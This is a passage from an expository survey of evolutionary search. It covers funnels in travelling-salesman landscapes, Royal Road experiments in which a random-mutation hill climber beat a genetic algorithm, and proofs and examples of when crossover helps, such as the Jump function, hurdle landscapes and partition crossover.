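Ochoa and Veerapen call the clusters *funnels*, a term from the study of protein folding. Once a search is deep in one funnel, a kick rarely takes it to another. On the distorted grid, the shortest tour was in one of the smaller funnels, and only one run in 100 found it.

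Cluster size doesn't fully explain the success rate. On the US map, the cluster with the shortest tour contained 94% of all the local optima, yet only 6% of runs succeeded. Among the best tenth of the local optima, that cluster split into two of about the same size. Clusters that look separate might also turn out to be connected if more runs were sampled.

Later work dealt with this second concern. *Mapping the Global Structure of TSP Fitness Landscapes* (Ochoa and Veerapen, 2017) describes a study by Hains, Whitley and Howe that ran iterated local search 1,000 times on each problem, stopping each run after 10,000 kicks in a row without improvement. The study treated the end points as the floors of separate funnels, which overestimated the number of funnels because it considered each run separately. When Ochoa and Veerapen combined 1,000 runs into one network, many of the supposed floors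 had a path down to a shorter tour that another run had found. Most of the problems they tested, with up to about 1,500 cities, still had several funnels.

The big valley therefore describes the landscape well at a large scale, but not near the best tours. Iterated search can get close to the shortest tour quickly and still miss it, and *How Perturbation Strength Shapes the Global Structure of TSP Fitness Landscapes* gives the same explanation. The restart arithmetic then applies again, with each iterated search counted as one run. On the drilling problem, p is 0.47, so it takes about two searches on average. On the distorted grid, p is about 0.01, so it takes about 100.

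Some problems have no valley. Tayarani-N. and Prügel-Bennett compared maps with problems in which the distance between each pair of cities is an independent random number. On the maps, shorter local optima were clearly closer to the best tour. With random distances, there was very little correlation between a local optimum's length and its closeness to the best tour, so good local optima give a population or a kicked tour little guidance toward the best one.

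### A population or a single tour?

Adaptive multi-start beat random restarts, but so did iterated local search, so the result doesn't show that a population is necessary. Bonachea, Ingerman and colleagues compared adaptive multi-start directly with random restarts in *An Improved Adaptive Multi-Start Approach to Finding Near-Optimal Solutions*. They improved Boese and colleagues' method by using Lin–Kernighan as the local search and by spending most of the budget on children rather than on the first population. Each child took legs from all the parents, and was more likely to include short legs and legs from good tours. A child replaced the worst tour in the population if it was shorter.

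They compared the population with iterated Lin–Kernighan, which restarted every 8,000 to 10,000 kicks and had slightly more total computing time. Three of the six standard problems they tested show the range of results. The figures are the excess over the shortest tour, averaged over ten trials.

| Cities | Population | Population's excess | Iterated search's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 20 | 0.041% | 0.018% |
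| 2,392 | 15 | 0.008% | 0.110% |
| 5,934 | 10 | 0.136% | 0.234% |

The population did better on average on all but the 666-city problem out of the six. The gaps are small compared with the several per cent between random restarts and iterated search in the 120-second test. They matter mainly to someone who wants a tour very close to the shortest, where a single search is likely to be stuck in the wrong funnel.

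A population can get stuck too. In a population of ten tours of a 1,000-city map, the tours became almost identical after about 1,300 children, and the best one stopped improving. A population of 20 gave better and more consistent results, but took five to ten times as long.

In preliminary tests on problems about ten times larger, the population instead did worse than iterated search. Bonachea and colleagues attribute this to the computation needed for each child, which requires a local search over the whole tour, while a kick in iterated search needs only a local repair. They suggest using iterated search to improve each child.

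## Why did a hill climber beat the genetic algorithm on a problem built for it?

On the travelling salesman problem, a population helped because good tours share legs. Genetic algorithms are meant to exploit this kind of similarity between good solutions through crossover. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, describe a landscape designed to reward this, but a simple hill climber solved it in about a tenth of the evaluations the genetic algorithm needed.

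### The building-block hypothesis

A *schema* is a pattern that fixes some positions of a string and leaves the others free. For example, the schema 1\*\*0, where an asterisk marks a free position, matches 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. A string of 64 bits matches 2⁶⁴ schemas, because each position can be fixed at its current value or left free. Evaluating one string therefore gives a little evidence about all of them at once, which Holland called *implicit parallelism*.

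The *building-block hypothesis*, also Holland's, is that a genetic algorithm first finds short schemas that raise the score, then uses crossover to combine them into longer ones that raise it further. The schemas need to be short because crossover is more likely to break long ones. In a 64-bit string, one-point crossover has 63 possible cuts, and only 7 of them fall inside a given run of eight adjacent bits, while all 63 separate the string's first bit from its last.

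Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, introduced a family of functions to test the idea. The simplest, *R1*, divides a 64-bit string into eight adjacent blocks of eight bits. A block of all 1s adds 8 points, and any other block adds nothing, even if it has seven 1s. The best string is all 1s and scores 64.

R1 seems ideal for a genetic algorithm because different strings can complete different blocks, and crossover can combine those blocks in one string. A hill climber that changes one bit at a time seems to have no gradient to follow, since up to eight bits must be right before the score rises.

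### The results

Mitchell and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm and three hill climbers 200 times each on R1. The genetic algorithm had a population of 128, used one-point crossover on 70% of pairs, and flipped each bit with probability 0.005. It capped each string's expected number of children at 1.5 per generation to stop one good string from taking over too quickly.

The hill climbers differed in how they chose and accepted changes.

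- *Steepest-ascent* hill climbing tries all 64 single-bit changes and takes the one that raises the score most.
- *Next-ascent* hill climbing tries the bits from left to right and takes each change that raises the score.
- *Random-mutation* hill climbing flips one bit at random and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher.

The steepest-ascent and next-ascent climbers restart from a random string when no change helps. Random-mutation hill climbing never restarts.

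| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 | 54,208 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | None succeeded within 256,000 | |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | None succeeded within 256,000 | |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 | 5,775 |

The result depended on which hill climber was used. In their 1992 experiments, on an earlier version of the function, Mitchell and colleagues tried only one. It never found the best string in 50 runs, so the genetic algorithm looked far superior. Richard Palmer later suggested random-mutation hill climbing.

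The effect also appears on problems other than R1. In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg tested simple stochastic hill climbers on two problems from the genetic-algorithm literature, a logic problem with eleven inputs and a job-scheduling problem. The hill climbers matched or beat the genetic algorithms that other researchers had designed for those problems.

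### Why accepting equal scores matters

On R1, a single change can raise the score only if some block has exactly seven 1s. About 78% of random strings have no such block, so a climber that accepts only improvements stops immediately. It can reach the best string only from a start in which every block already has seven or eight 1s, which has a probability of (9/256)⁸, or about 1 in 430 billion. Steepest ascent uses at least 65 evaluations per start, so 256,000 evaluations allow fewer than 4,000 starts.

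On the same plateau, random-mutation hill climbing instead accepts flips that leave the score unchanged. Flips inside an incomplete block usually do, so the block's eight bits wander at random through their 256 patterns until they are all 1s and the score rises by 8. From then on, any flip inside the block lowers the score, so the climber rejects it and the block stays complete. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that accepting flips that don't change the score lets the climber explore plateaus.

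For a single block of K bits, the wandering takes slightly more than 2^K flips on average. The excess comes from revisiting patterns, since successive patterns differ in only one bit. For K = 8, the average is 301.2 flips.

With N blocks, the climber finds them one after another.

1. At the start all N blocks are incomplete. Each receives only 1/N of the flips, but N of them are wandering at once, so the first completion still takes about 301 flips.
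2. When one block is complete, 1/N of the flips land in it and are wasted. The next completion takes N/(N − 1) times as long.
3. When only one block remains, just 1/N of the flips are useful, so it takes N times as long.

The expected total is 301.2 × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). The sum in brackets is close to ln N + 0.58, so for blocks of K bits the total is roughly 2^K N (ln N + 0.58). With K = N = 8, this approximation gives about 5,440 evaluations, while the more exact first formula gives 6,549. The observed mean was 6,179, with a standard error of 186.

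### Hitchhiking

The genetic algorithm's main problem was *hitchhiking*, in which useless bits spread through the population because they sit on the same string as a useful block. It happens in four steps.

1. A string happens to have block 2 complete. It scores 8 when most strings score 0, so selection gives it extra children.
2. The children inherit the rest of the string too, including any 0s in block 3, although these contributed nothing to the score.
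3. Crossover can remove those 0s only by cutting between them and block 2. For a 0 right next to block 2, only 1 of the 63 possible cuts does this. For a 0 at the start of block 8, 41 of them do.
4. Once most strings carry the same 0s in block 3, the missing 1s have to come from mutation, which changes block 3 in only about 5 of every 128 children.

The takeover can be fast even with the limit on children. If a string and all its descendants had 1.5 children each, it would have about 130 descendants after 12 generations. After that, the population explores block 3 more slowly than the hill climber, whose random flips change that block about 16 times in every 128.

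Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes a typical run. Blocks 2, 4 and 8 each appeared in two strings of the first population, and the other five blocks appeared in none. Strings with blocks 2 and 4 multiplied quickly, and many of them had 0s in block 3. A complete block 3 appeared early and spread a little, but the strings with blocks 2 and 4 soon crowded it out, and the same happened when it reappeared.

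One-point crossover made recovery harder. Suppose one parent has blocks 2 and 4 and the other has only block 3. A child with all three must take block 3 from one parent and the blocks on either side of it from the other, which is impossible with a single cut.

The 1992 experiments give independent evidence that hitchhiking slows the search. The original function gave bonuses for completing adjacent pairs of blocks and adjacent groups of four, which Mitchell and colleagues expected to act as stepping stones. The genetic algorithm took 590 generations on average with the bonuses and 427 without them. A string with a completed pair scored 32, against 8 for a string with a single block, so its copies took over the population. They carried its 0s in unfinished blocks and replaced strings that had made progress on those blocks. Crossover still helped, because a version without it took 1,022 generations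 on the function with bonuses.

### Is hitchhiking the whole explanation?

Howard and Sheppard, in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, tried to measure how much of the failure was due to hitchhiking. They simulated a genetic algorithm that tracks only which blocks each string has completed and treats the bits of every incomplete block as freshly random in each generation, so useless bits can't spread. This version needed about 18,432 evaluations on average, compared with 64,490 for their ordinary genetic algorithm with the same settings.

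Removing hitchhiking therefore cut the number of evaluations by about 70%, but the genetic algorithm still needed three times as many as the hill climber. The model also favored the genetic algorithm, since a real population doesn't automatically get fresh random bits.

Howard and Sheppard attribute the rest to the small population and the extra evaluations a larger one would need. In a population of 128, a newly completed block may exist in only one or two strings, so it can be lost by chance. In the 1992 runs, blocks often appeared, vanished within a generation or two, and had to be found again. Howard and Sheppard calculated that 128 strings free of both chance losses and hitchhiking would need about 3,900 evaluations, fewer than the hill climber needs.

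A larger population reduces both problems but requires more evaluations per generation. With about 8,000 strings, the real genetic algorithm needed as few generations as the loss-free model predicted, but the first generation alone required more evaluations than the hill climber's entire search. The best compromise was a population of about 500, which took 33,041 evaluations on average, still more than five times as many as the hill climber.

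The hill climber avoids this trade-off because R1 lets one string collect all the blocks. No block interferes with another, so the climber never has to give one up to gain the next. Mitchell attributes its advantage to exploring steadily, bit by bit, without losing what it has found.

### The idealised genetic algorithm

To see how fast a genetic algorithm could be if the building-block hypothesis held perfectly, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an *idealised genetic algorithm*. It works on one string at a time:

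1. Draw a completely random string and check whether it contains any complete blocks.
2. Save the first string that does.
3. Whenever a new string contains a block that the saved string lacks, copy that block into the saved string at once.
4. Stop when the saved string has every block.

A given block is complete in a random string with probability 1/2^K. After t random strings, the probability that each of the N blocks has been complete in at least one of them is (1 − (1 − 1/2^K)^t)^N. The average number of strings needed is close to 2^K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or roughly 2^K (ln N + 0.58). With K = N = 8, the sum gives 696 and the rough formula about 680. The mean in 200 simulated runs was also 696.

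The table compares the expected evaluations at each stage.

| Blocks still missing | Hill climber, evaluations to the next block | Idealised algorithm, evaluations to the next block |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 301 | 32 |
| 7 | 344 | 37 |
| 6 | 402 | 43 |
| 5 | 482 | 51 |
| 4 | 602 | 64 |
| 3 | 803 | 85 |
| 2 | 1,205 | 128 |
| 1 | 2,410 | 256 |
| Total | 6,549 | 696 |

The idealised algorithm is faster by a factor of about N. Each flip by the hill climber gives a new pattern in only one block, while each new random string gives a new pattern in all eight. The hill climber also wastes flips on completed blocks, whereas the idealised algorithm can keep a finished block and still use all of the next string to look for the others.

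The idealised algorithm isn't a usable method, because it is told in advance which blocks matter. An ordinary search on R1 shows that a string scores 8, but not which eight bits earned the points. Mitchell and Forrest note that anyone who knew which blocks matter would already know the solution. Partial knowledge of a problem can also save evaluations, though. Mitchell and colleagues use 696 as a lower bound for real genetic algorithms. Howard and Sheppard object that this bound is unrealistic, because the idealised algorithm also does no work to maintain a population and its operators are little like real mutation and crossover.

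### Four conditions that pull against one another

Mitchell and colleagues used the comparison to list what a real genetic algorithm needs in order to approach the idealised one.

- Independent samples: the population must be large enough, selection slow enough and mutation frequent enough that no position has the same value in nearly every string.
- Preserved blocks: selection must be strong enough to keep the blocks already found, but not so strong that hitchhikers spread with them.
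- Fast recombination: crossover must combine two blocks in much less time than it takes to discover them.
- Many blocks: the string must be long enough for the factor of N to outweigh the genetic algorithm's other costs.

Some of these requirements conflict. With a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit, a complete block of eight survives copying 96% of the time. Raising the rate to 0.05 would give more varied samples, but a third of the copies would lose the block. Stronger selection protects blocks but also makes hitchhiking worse, and a larger population requires more evaluations.

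The hill climber's disadvantage grows with the number of blocks. Suppose a real genetic algorithm needs ten times as many evaluations as the idealised one. With 8 blocks it needs about 6,960 and narrowly loses to the hill climber. With 100 blocks it needs about 13,300, while the hill climber needs about 156,000. A real algorithm might not stay within a factor of ten on longer strings, since it would probably need a larger population to hold more blocks.

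### The follow-up functions

Mitchell and colleagues then changed the landscape to suit these conditions. Their function *R3* separated the blocks with 24 bits that had no effect on the score, which gave crossover more room to cut between a block and its neighbours. It also gave only small rewards for progress, and they used a population of 2,000. Hitchhiking fell sharply, and the population kept copies of all eight blocks throughout each run. Because they changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Howard and Sheppard note that on R1, separating the blocks made little difference.

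*R4* dropped the separating bits and doubled the string to 128 bits, with sixteen blocks of eight. A string with no complete block scores 1.0, and each level it reaches adds 0.2. Level 1 requires one complete block, level 2 a particular adjacent pair, level 3 a group of four and level 4 a group of eight. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill climbing took about the same time to reach level 1. The genetic algorithm reached levels 2 and 3 much faster, and reached level 3 about twice as often. Neither method reached level 4 before the runs ended.

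The genetic algorithm won partly because of the new scoring rule, as well as the longer string. On R1, every completed block raises the score, so the hill climber keeps it. On R4, a string with blocks 1 and 2 complete gains nothing from completing block 3 alone. Later flips can break block 3, so the climber reaches the next level only when all 16 bits of blocks 3 and 4 are 1s at the same time. A population can keep one pair in one string and the other pair in another, both with a score of 1.4. Crossover at the border between the pairs then produces a string at level 3.

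Mitchell and colleagues call the R4 results preliminary and describe their functions as idealised test cases rather than realistic problems. Prügel-Bennett later built another artificial landscape on which a genetic algorithm beat hill climbers, in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (2004). *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) analyses redesigned Royal Road functions mathematically.

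Holland tried to reduce hitchhiking by changing the algorithm instead. He traced the problem to high reproduction rates, since the best string in a typical genetic algorithm has two or more children per generation. Lowering that number to 1.1 or 1.2 would slow the string's spread through the population, but the extra child would then depend on chance, and a rare good string might wait many generations for it. His *cohort genetic algorithm* divides the population into groups that breed in turn. Every string has the same number of children, but higher-scoring strings join groups that breed sooner, so they leave more descendants over time.

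*A Comparison of Cohort GA with Canonical Serial and Island-Model Distributed GA's* (Pei, 2000) tested one version of the cohort genetic algorithm on a Royal Road function and a second test function. It did worse than the ordinary genetic algorithms because its population became too uniform in a different way. A small change to how it assigned children to groups could change its performance dramatically.

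## Where has recombination been proved or shown to help?

On the Royal Road function R4, crossover helped because different strings held different parts of the solution, but the runs ended before either method reached the optimum. The clearest proofs that crossover helps concern a simpler function, on which mutation almost never makes the last step to the optimum.

### The Jump function

*Jump* scores strings of n bits. It rewards 1s, except for a gap of width k just below the top.

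- A string with at most n − k ones scores its number of ones plus k.
- The string of all ones scores n + k.
- Any other string scores n minus its number of ones.

With n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100. Strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones score 3, 2 and 1, and the string of all ones scores 104. A hill climber soon reaches 96 ones and stops there, because adding another one cuts its score from 100 to 3. Restarts don't help, because a climb can reach the string of all ones only if it starts within one bit of it.

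The strings with exactly k zeros form a plateau. To get from the plateau to the top in one step, mutation has to flip all k zeros and nothing else. If it flips each bit with probability 1/n, this happens with probability (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), so the search needs on the order of n^k evaluations. In the example, it needs 262 million evaluations on average, or about 20 million with the best mutation rate, k/n.

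Suppose two strings on the plateau have their four zeros in different places. They differ in eight positions, and in each of these one parent has a 1. Uniform crossover gives the child all eight 1s with probability 1/256. In general, when each parent has k zeros, the probability is 4^(−k). Mutation must then leave the other 92 bits unchanged, which happens about 40% of the time, so this pair needs 645 children on average to produce the best string.

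Crossover can't repair a zero that both parents share, so mutation has to flip it. The table shows how much this slows the search if the same pair breeds every time.

| Zeros the parents share | Positions in which they differ | Average number of children needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 645 |
| 1 | 6 | 16,300 |
| 2 | 4 | 412,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4 million |
| 4 | 0 | 262 million |

Each shared zero makes the search about 25 times longer, because it multiplies the number of children by about 100, while the two unshared zeros it replaces, one in each parent, multiply it by only 4. Crossover also becomes slow if the gap is wide, since the factor 4^k is about a trillion when k = 20.

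### Keeping the parents different

Two strings picked at random from the plateau have no zeros in common 85% of the time. A real population is less varied, because its members descend from a few early strings and copies of one string can replace the others by chance. The theory of crossover on Jump is therefore mostly about whether a population stays varied.

Most of this work studies an algorithm that keeps μ strings and makes one child at a time. The child replaces one of the worst strings if it scores at least as well. A fraction p_c of the children come from crossover followed by mutation, and the rest from mutation alone. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) review the earlier results and add their own in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*. The table gives upper bounds on the average number of evaluations, leaving out constant factors.

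| Result | Evaluations | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and Wegener (2002) | A polynomial in n, plus 4^k/p_c | p_c at most about 1/(kn), k at most about log n |
| Kötzing and colleagues | μn log n + e^(6k) μ^(k+2) k/p_c | p_c at most about k/n |
| Dang and colleagues, with a rule that favours diversity | n log n + μ²kn log(μk) + 4^k/p_c | Ties between equal scores go to the more varied population |
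| Dang and colleagues, without the rule | n^(k−1) log n | Every child comes from crossover, best population size |
| Doerr and colleagues | n^(k−1) | Constant p_c, best population size |
| Opris and colleagues | μn log k + 4^k/p_c | p_c at most about 1/k, μ at least about kn, several children per pair |

Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover can speed up an evolutionary algorithm. They showed that, in a population of μ strings with k zeros each, mutation spreads the zeros so that at most μ/(2k) strings have a zero in any given position. With 800 strings and k = 4, that limit is 100 strings. A parent with four zeros therefore shares a zero position with at most 400 strings, which leaves at least half the population as ideal partners. But they couldn't rule out that crossover would destroy this variety, so their proof only covers using crossover for about one child in 400 when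 the string length n is 100.

The bounds for frequent crossover were much weaker. Dang and colleagues proved that two parents often differ, but not that they differ in more than one pair of positions. One such pair saves a factor of only about n/4 (see the earlier table).

Opris and colleagues closed most of this gap by calculating how much variety a population settles into as mutation adds differences and random replacement removes them. Without crossover, their formula for n = 100 and k = 4 gives an average difference between two strings of about 0.6 positions in a population of 10. This rises to 3.8 positions with 100 strings, 6.1 with 400 and 7.0 with 1,000. A population several times larger than n therefore comes close to the largest possible difference, which is 8.

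They then showed that crossover disturbs this balance only slightly if each pair of parents has several children and only the best of them competes for a place. If each pair had only one child, the offspring of similar parents would survive more often, because parents that differ in eight positions produce a child on the plateau only 27% of the time, while identical parents nearly always do. Opris and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for the ordinary algorithm.

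### Choosing distant parents

In all these proofs, mutation supplies the variety and crossover can reduce it. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, showed that crossover can maintain variety if the algorithm often mates the two most different strings in its population. They proved a bound of k4^k n log n evaluations, again ignoring constants, for an algorithm with no special rule for replacing strings.

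Random replacement can remove one of the algorithm's two most distant strings and so reduce the maximum distance in the population. Suppose these two strings have zeros at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and at 1, 2, 5, 6, so they differ in four positions, and a third string has zeros at 1, 2, 3, 5. Crossing the distant pair produces, with probability 1/16, a child with zeros at 1, 2, 4, 6, which also differs from the third string in four positions. The population then has two separate pairs at the maximum distance, so losing one string no longer reduces that distance. More such pairs accumulate, which gives mutation time to produce a pair that differs in six positions.

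For n = 100 and k = 4, the constants in the proof require a population of about 190,000, although such proofs usually call for far larger populations than are needed in practice. The algorithm also has to compare every new string with all the others to find distant pairs, which takes computing time but no evaluations.

A different algorithm gets across the gap without any variety in its population, because it uses crossover to repair mutations. Eremeev and Topchii (2026), in *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima*, analyse a genetic algorithm that keeps a single string. Each round has two stages:

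1. Make many copies of the string and flip the same number of randomly chosen bits in each. Keep the copy with the highest score.
2. Cross that copy with the original many times, taking each bit from the copy with a small probability. Keep the best child if it scores at least as well as the original.

Suppose a round flips 13 bits in each copy. A copy in which all four zeros become 1s also gains nine new zeros, which leaves it with 91 ones. Every other copy has at most 89, so the algorithm can identify the good copy by its score. The second stage then has to produce a child that takes the four good changes and none of the nine bad ones. A good copy appears about once in 5,500 tries, and such a child about once in 3,100. If each round makes that many tries at each stage, the algorithm reaches the optimum after about 21,000 evaluations on average, compared with 262 million for mutation alone.

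Earlier work put the escape time at roughly (n/k)^(k/2) times a factor that grows exponentially with k. Eremeev and Topchii reduce that factor by more than 2^k.

### The hurdle landscape

In 2004 Prügel-Bennett introduced a landscape with a series of hurdles on the way up, whereas Jump has a single gap at the end. *Memetic Algorithms Outperform Evolutionary Algorithms in Multimodal Optimisation* (Nguyen and Sudholt, 2020) gives the formula for this landscape. A string with z zeros scores −⌈z/w⌉ − rem(z, w)/w, where w is the width of a hurdle, ⌈z/w⌉ is z/w rounded up, and rem(z, w) is the remainder when z is divided by w. With w = 10, the scores near the top are as follows.

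| Zeros | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.1 | −1 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.1 | 0 |

Every string whose number of zeros is a multiple of 10 is a local maximum. From 10 zeros, the only better string is the global maximum, so mutation alone has to flip ten bits at once. With n = 100 this takes more than 10²⁰ evaluations on average, or about 10¹⁴ at the best mutation rate. Restarted hill climbing reaches the global maximum only if it starts with fewer than ten zeros, and fewer than one random string in 10¹⁷ has so few.

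In Prügel-Bennett's experiments, a genetic algorithm beat two kinds of hill climber even without crossover, and crossover improved it substantially. Nguyen and Sudholt studied simpler algorithms, where they could prove how much each component contributes.

Their main gain comes from running a local search after each mutation. From 10 zeros, mutation then needs to flip only two of them, which happens about once in 595 tries. The resulting string with 8 zeros scores −1.8, and the local search climbs from there through 7 zeros, which scores −1.7, to the top. The average number of evaluations grows in proportion to n³/w² when the local search accepts the first improvement it finds, compared with n^w for mutation alone. Wider hurdles make the problem harder for mutation alone but easier for the combination, because a string at the last hurdle has more pairs of zeros that mutation can flip.

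Adding crossover and a second string reduces the bound to n² log(n/w)/w. If both strings have 10 zeros and share nine of them, crossover removes the unshared zeros with probability 1/4, and mutation then needs to flip only one of the other nine. Both happen about once in 118 tries. The strings easily come to differ this way because a local search starting from 9 zeros often goes back to 10 by changing a different bit.

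On this landscape, adding local search helps far more than adding crossover. Nguyen and Sudholt also point out that random local search can solve the problem efficiently if noise sometimes makes it accept a worse string. So the result shows that crossover can speed up a good method, but not that it is needed to cross hurdles.

### Selection under noise

Baum, Boneh and Garrett (2001), in *Where Genetic Algorithms excel*, studied the *additive search problem*, whose landscape has no gaps. The problem resembles the game Mastermind: the aim is to find a hidden string, and each correct position adds to the score. They tested a genetic algorithm called *culling*, which discards the lower-scoring part of each generation and breeds from the rest. When the scores were noisy, culling beat every other method they knew of. They hadn't previously found a problem on which any genetic algorithm did this.

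A made-up example shows how a population can help with noise. Suppose the hidden string has 100 bits, so the scores of random strings have a standard deviation of 5, and each evaluation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10. A hill climber that compares two strings differing in one bit, after evaluating each once, picks the better one only 53% of the time. It would need about 200 evaluations of each string to be right 84% of the time, and the right choice gains one point.

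If selection keeps the half of 200 random strings with the best noisy scores, the survivors' true scores average about 1.8 points above those of the whole generation. Many individual choices are wrong, but the errors largely cancel out because selection judges 100 positions at once. Recombining the survivors preserves the higher average and produces new differences for the next round of selection.

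Standard genetic algorithms did much worse than hill climbing on the additive search problem, even though the problem satisfies the schema theorem, Holland's result that short schemas with above-average scores spread through a population. Baum and colleagues also tried a version with many more schemas, to see whether genetic algorithms would achieve implicit parallelism. The genetic algorithms didn't, but an algorithm they designed to search the schemas explicitly did. Spreading good schemas therefore isn't enough, and the advantage depends on how the algorithm selects and breeds.

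### Cutting two tours into independent pieces

For the travelling salesman problem, a crossover method can use the map to find out which parts of two good tours it can swap. Hains (2011), in *Generalized Partition Crossover for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, illustrates the idea with two tours of fifteen cities:

- a-b-c-d-e-f-g-i-h-j-k-l-m-n-o
- a-b-c-d-e-f-g-h-i-j-k-l-n-o-m

Both tours return to a at the end. They differ only between g and j, and between l and a. In each stretch, both tours visit the same cities and start and end in the same places, so we can swap either stretch between the tours and still have valid tours. Two stretches with two versions each give four tours, two of which are the parents.

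A tour's length is the total length of the legs that both parents share plus the lengths of the stretches where they differ. Suppose two parents, P and Q, share legs totalling 60 and differ in three stretches.

| Stretch | Length in P | Length in Q | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| 2 | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 41 | 38 | 38 |
| Shared legs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole tour | 158 | 154 | 150 |

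There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose the stretches, with total lengths of 150, 153, 154, 155, 157, 158, 159 and 162. Picking the shorter version of each stretch takes three comparisons and gives the shortest of the eight tours. With q stretches, q comparisons give the shortest of 2^q tours. Ordinary crossover would choose the versions at random, so on average it would find the shortest tour once in eight tries, or once in 2^q tries with q stretches.

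*Generalised partition crossover* finds the pieces as follows:

1. Lay one tour over the other and remove all the legs they share.
2. Find the groups of cities that the remaining legs connect.
3. Treat a group as a separate piece if cutting two shared legs would detach it. Merge the groups that don't qualify into one large piece.
4. Take the shorter path through each separate piece. Make two children, one with each parent's version of the large piece.

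The method's running time grows linearly with the number of cities. The method isn't a black-box search, because it uses the lengths of parts of a tour.

Hains tested it on six problems with 500 to 1,817 cities. Pairs of parents from 2-opt had between 2.6 and 5 usable pieces on average. Pairs from the stronger 3-opt averaged between 9 and 26, probably because better tours share more legs. With 26 pieces, the method picks the best of about 67 million tours. Almost every child of 3-opt parents was shorter than both parents.

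At least 94% of the children of 2-opt parents were already local optima, as were between 49% and 78% of the children of 3-opt parents. Hains calls this *tunnelling*, since the search moves from two local optima directly to a third without having to improve a worse tour first.

A genetic algorithm that combined this crossover with Lin–Kernighan local search found shorter tours than iterated Lin–Kernighan with the same number of local searches. It could also combine tours from different funnels, which is hard for a search that changes one tour at a time. But it didn't always find the shortest tour. In many runs, the population soon contained every leg of that tour, but the algorithm couldn't assemble them because the pieces didn't separate cleanly. The crossover also never adds a leg that neither parent has, so the algorithm relies on local search for new legs.

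### Two objections

These successes come from problems and methods that suit crossover, and ordinary genetic algorithms do less well on a broader range of problems. In *Genetic Algorithms and Explicit Search Statistics*, Baluja compared seven methods on 34 problems from the genetic-algorithm literature, including finding tours, scheduling jobs, packing, and setting the weights of small neural networks. The methods were two genetic algorithms, three versions of restarted hill climbing and two versions of *population-based incremental learning*. Each run had 200,000 evaluations.

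Population-based incremental learning doesn't keep a population from one generation to the next. It keeps one probability for each position of the string:

1. Set every probability of a 1 to 0.5.
2. Draw 100 strings from these probabilities and evaluate them.
3. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards the best string. If that string has a 1 in some position, the probability there rises from 0.5 to 0.55.
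4. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The simpler methods found better answers than the genetic algorithms on many of the problems. Baluja argues that a genetic algorithm's population indirectly stores statistics about good strings, which the vector of probabilities stores directly. Baum and colleagues similarly found that an algorithm based on averages performed about as well as culling on many problems.

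The comparison is limited because both genetic algorithms had populations of only 100, and because Baluja chose encodings that were easy to reproduce, warning that other encodings might give better results. In a smaller set of tests, genetic algorithms with ten separate populations that occasionally interbred often beat those with one. Each population settled on its own solution, so crossover between populations could combine different solutions. But ten vectors of probabilities that interbred in the same way did even better on many problems, although the genetic algorithms had at least twice as many evaluations.

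In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-Based Search*, Jones (1995) raised a different objection, that crossover may help only because it makes large random changes, which a method without a population could also make. The "headless chicken" test, described in Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), checks for this by replacing one of the two parents with a random string and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. If the algorithm does just as well, the second parent wasn't contributing useful information, and there is little reason to keep a population.

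Crossover can appear to succeed even when recombining members of the population gives no advantage. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by swapping parts of their code, crossing a program with a random one has worked as well as, or better than, crossing it with another member of the population.

### When crossover still has an advantage

Crossover on Jump easily passes Jones's test. With n = 100 and k = 4, a partner from the plateau with zeros in different positions produces the best string about once in 645 tries. A random partner has about 50 zeros, and the child would have to inherit none of them, so the chance is below 1 in 10¹⁴. Partition crossover should also pass, because a random tour shares so few legs with a good one that there would be almost nowhere to cut.

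In both cases, the second parent is good and has something the first one lacks. Being good isn't enough, as with the randomly placed peaks, because the parts of a solution must still be useful after the rest has changed. Any 1 on the plateau of Jump meets this condition, and partition crossover ensures it by cutting only where the pieces don't affect one another. Crossover that cuts at random places doesn't ensure it unless the encoding puts related bits close together.

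The population must also stay diverse. Large populations, separate populations and mating distant parents all help, but they take extra evaluations or computing time. Jump makes diversity look easier to maintain than it usually is. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that a successful crossover on Jump ends the search, so the diversity it uses up doesn't matter. Most problems require many successful crossovers. In a simple model from the same paper, spreading one new useful bit through the population halves its diversity, so mutation or local search has to restore it before crossover can help again.

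Even then, crossover is worthwhile only if simpler methods can't make the same improvement with little computation. On R1, the hill climber could collect the blocks one at a time, so it didn't need a second parent. If each position contributes to the score independently, a vector of probabilities can record which values are good without storing whole strings. The vector doesn't record which values belong together, so Baluja suggests tracking pairs of positions as the next step. Crossover between whole solutions is more useful when groups of values have to stay together and different solutions contain different good groups, as in tours that are each best in a different part of the map.

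## How can a population find the best region of a continuous landscape?

A population can help on a continuous landscape by covering a wide area, as well as by supplying parents for crossover. Comparing its members' scores can reveal a region's overall slope, even where the gradient at each point leads to a nearby local optimum.

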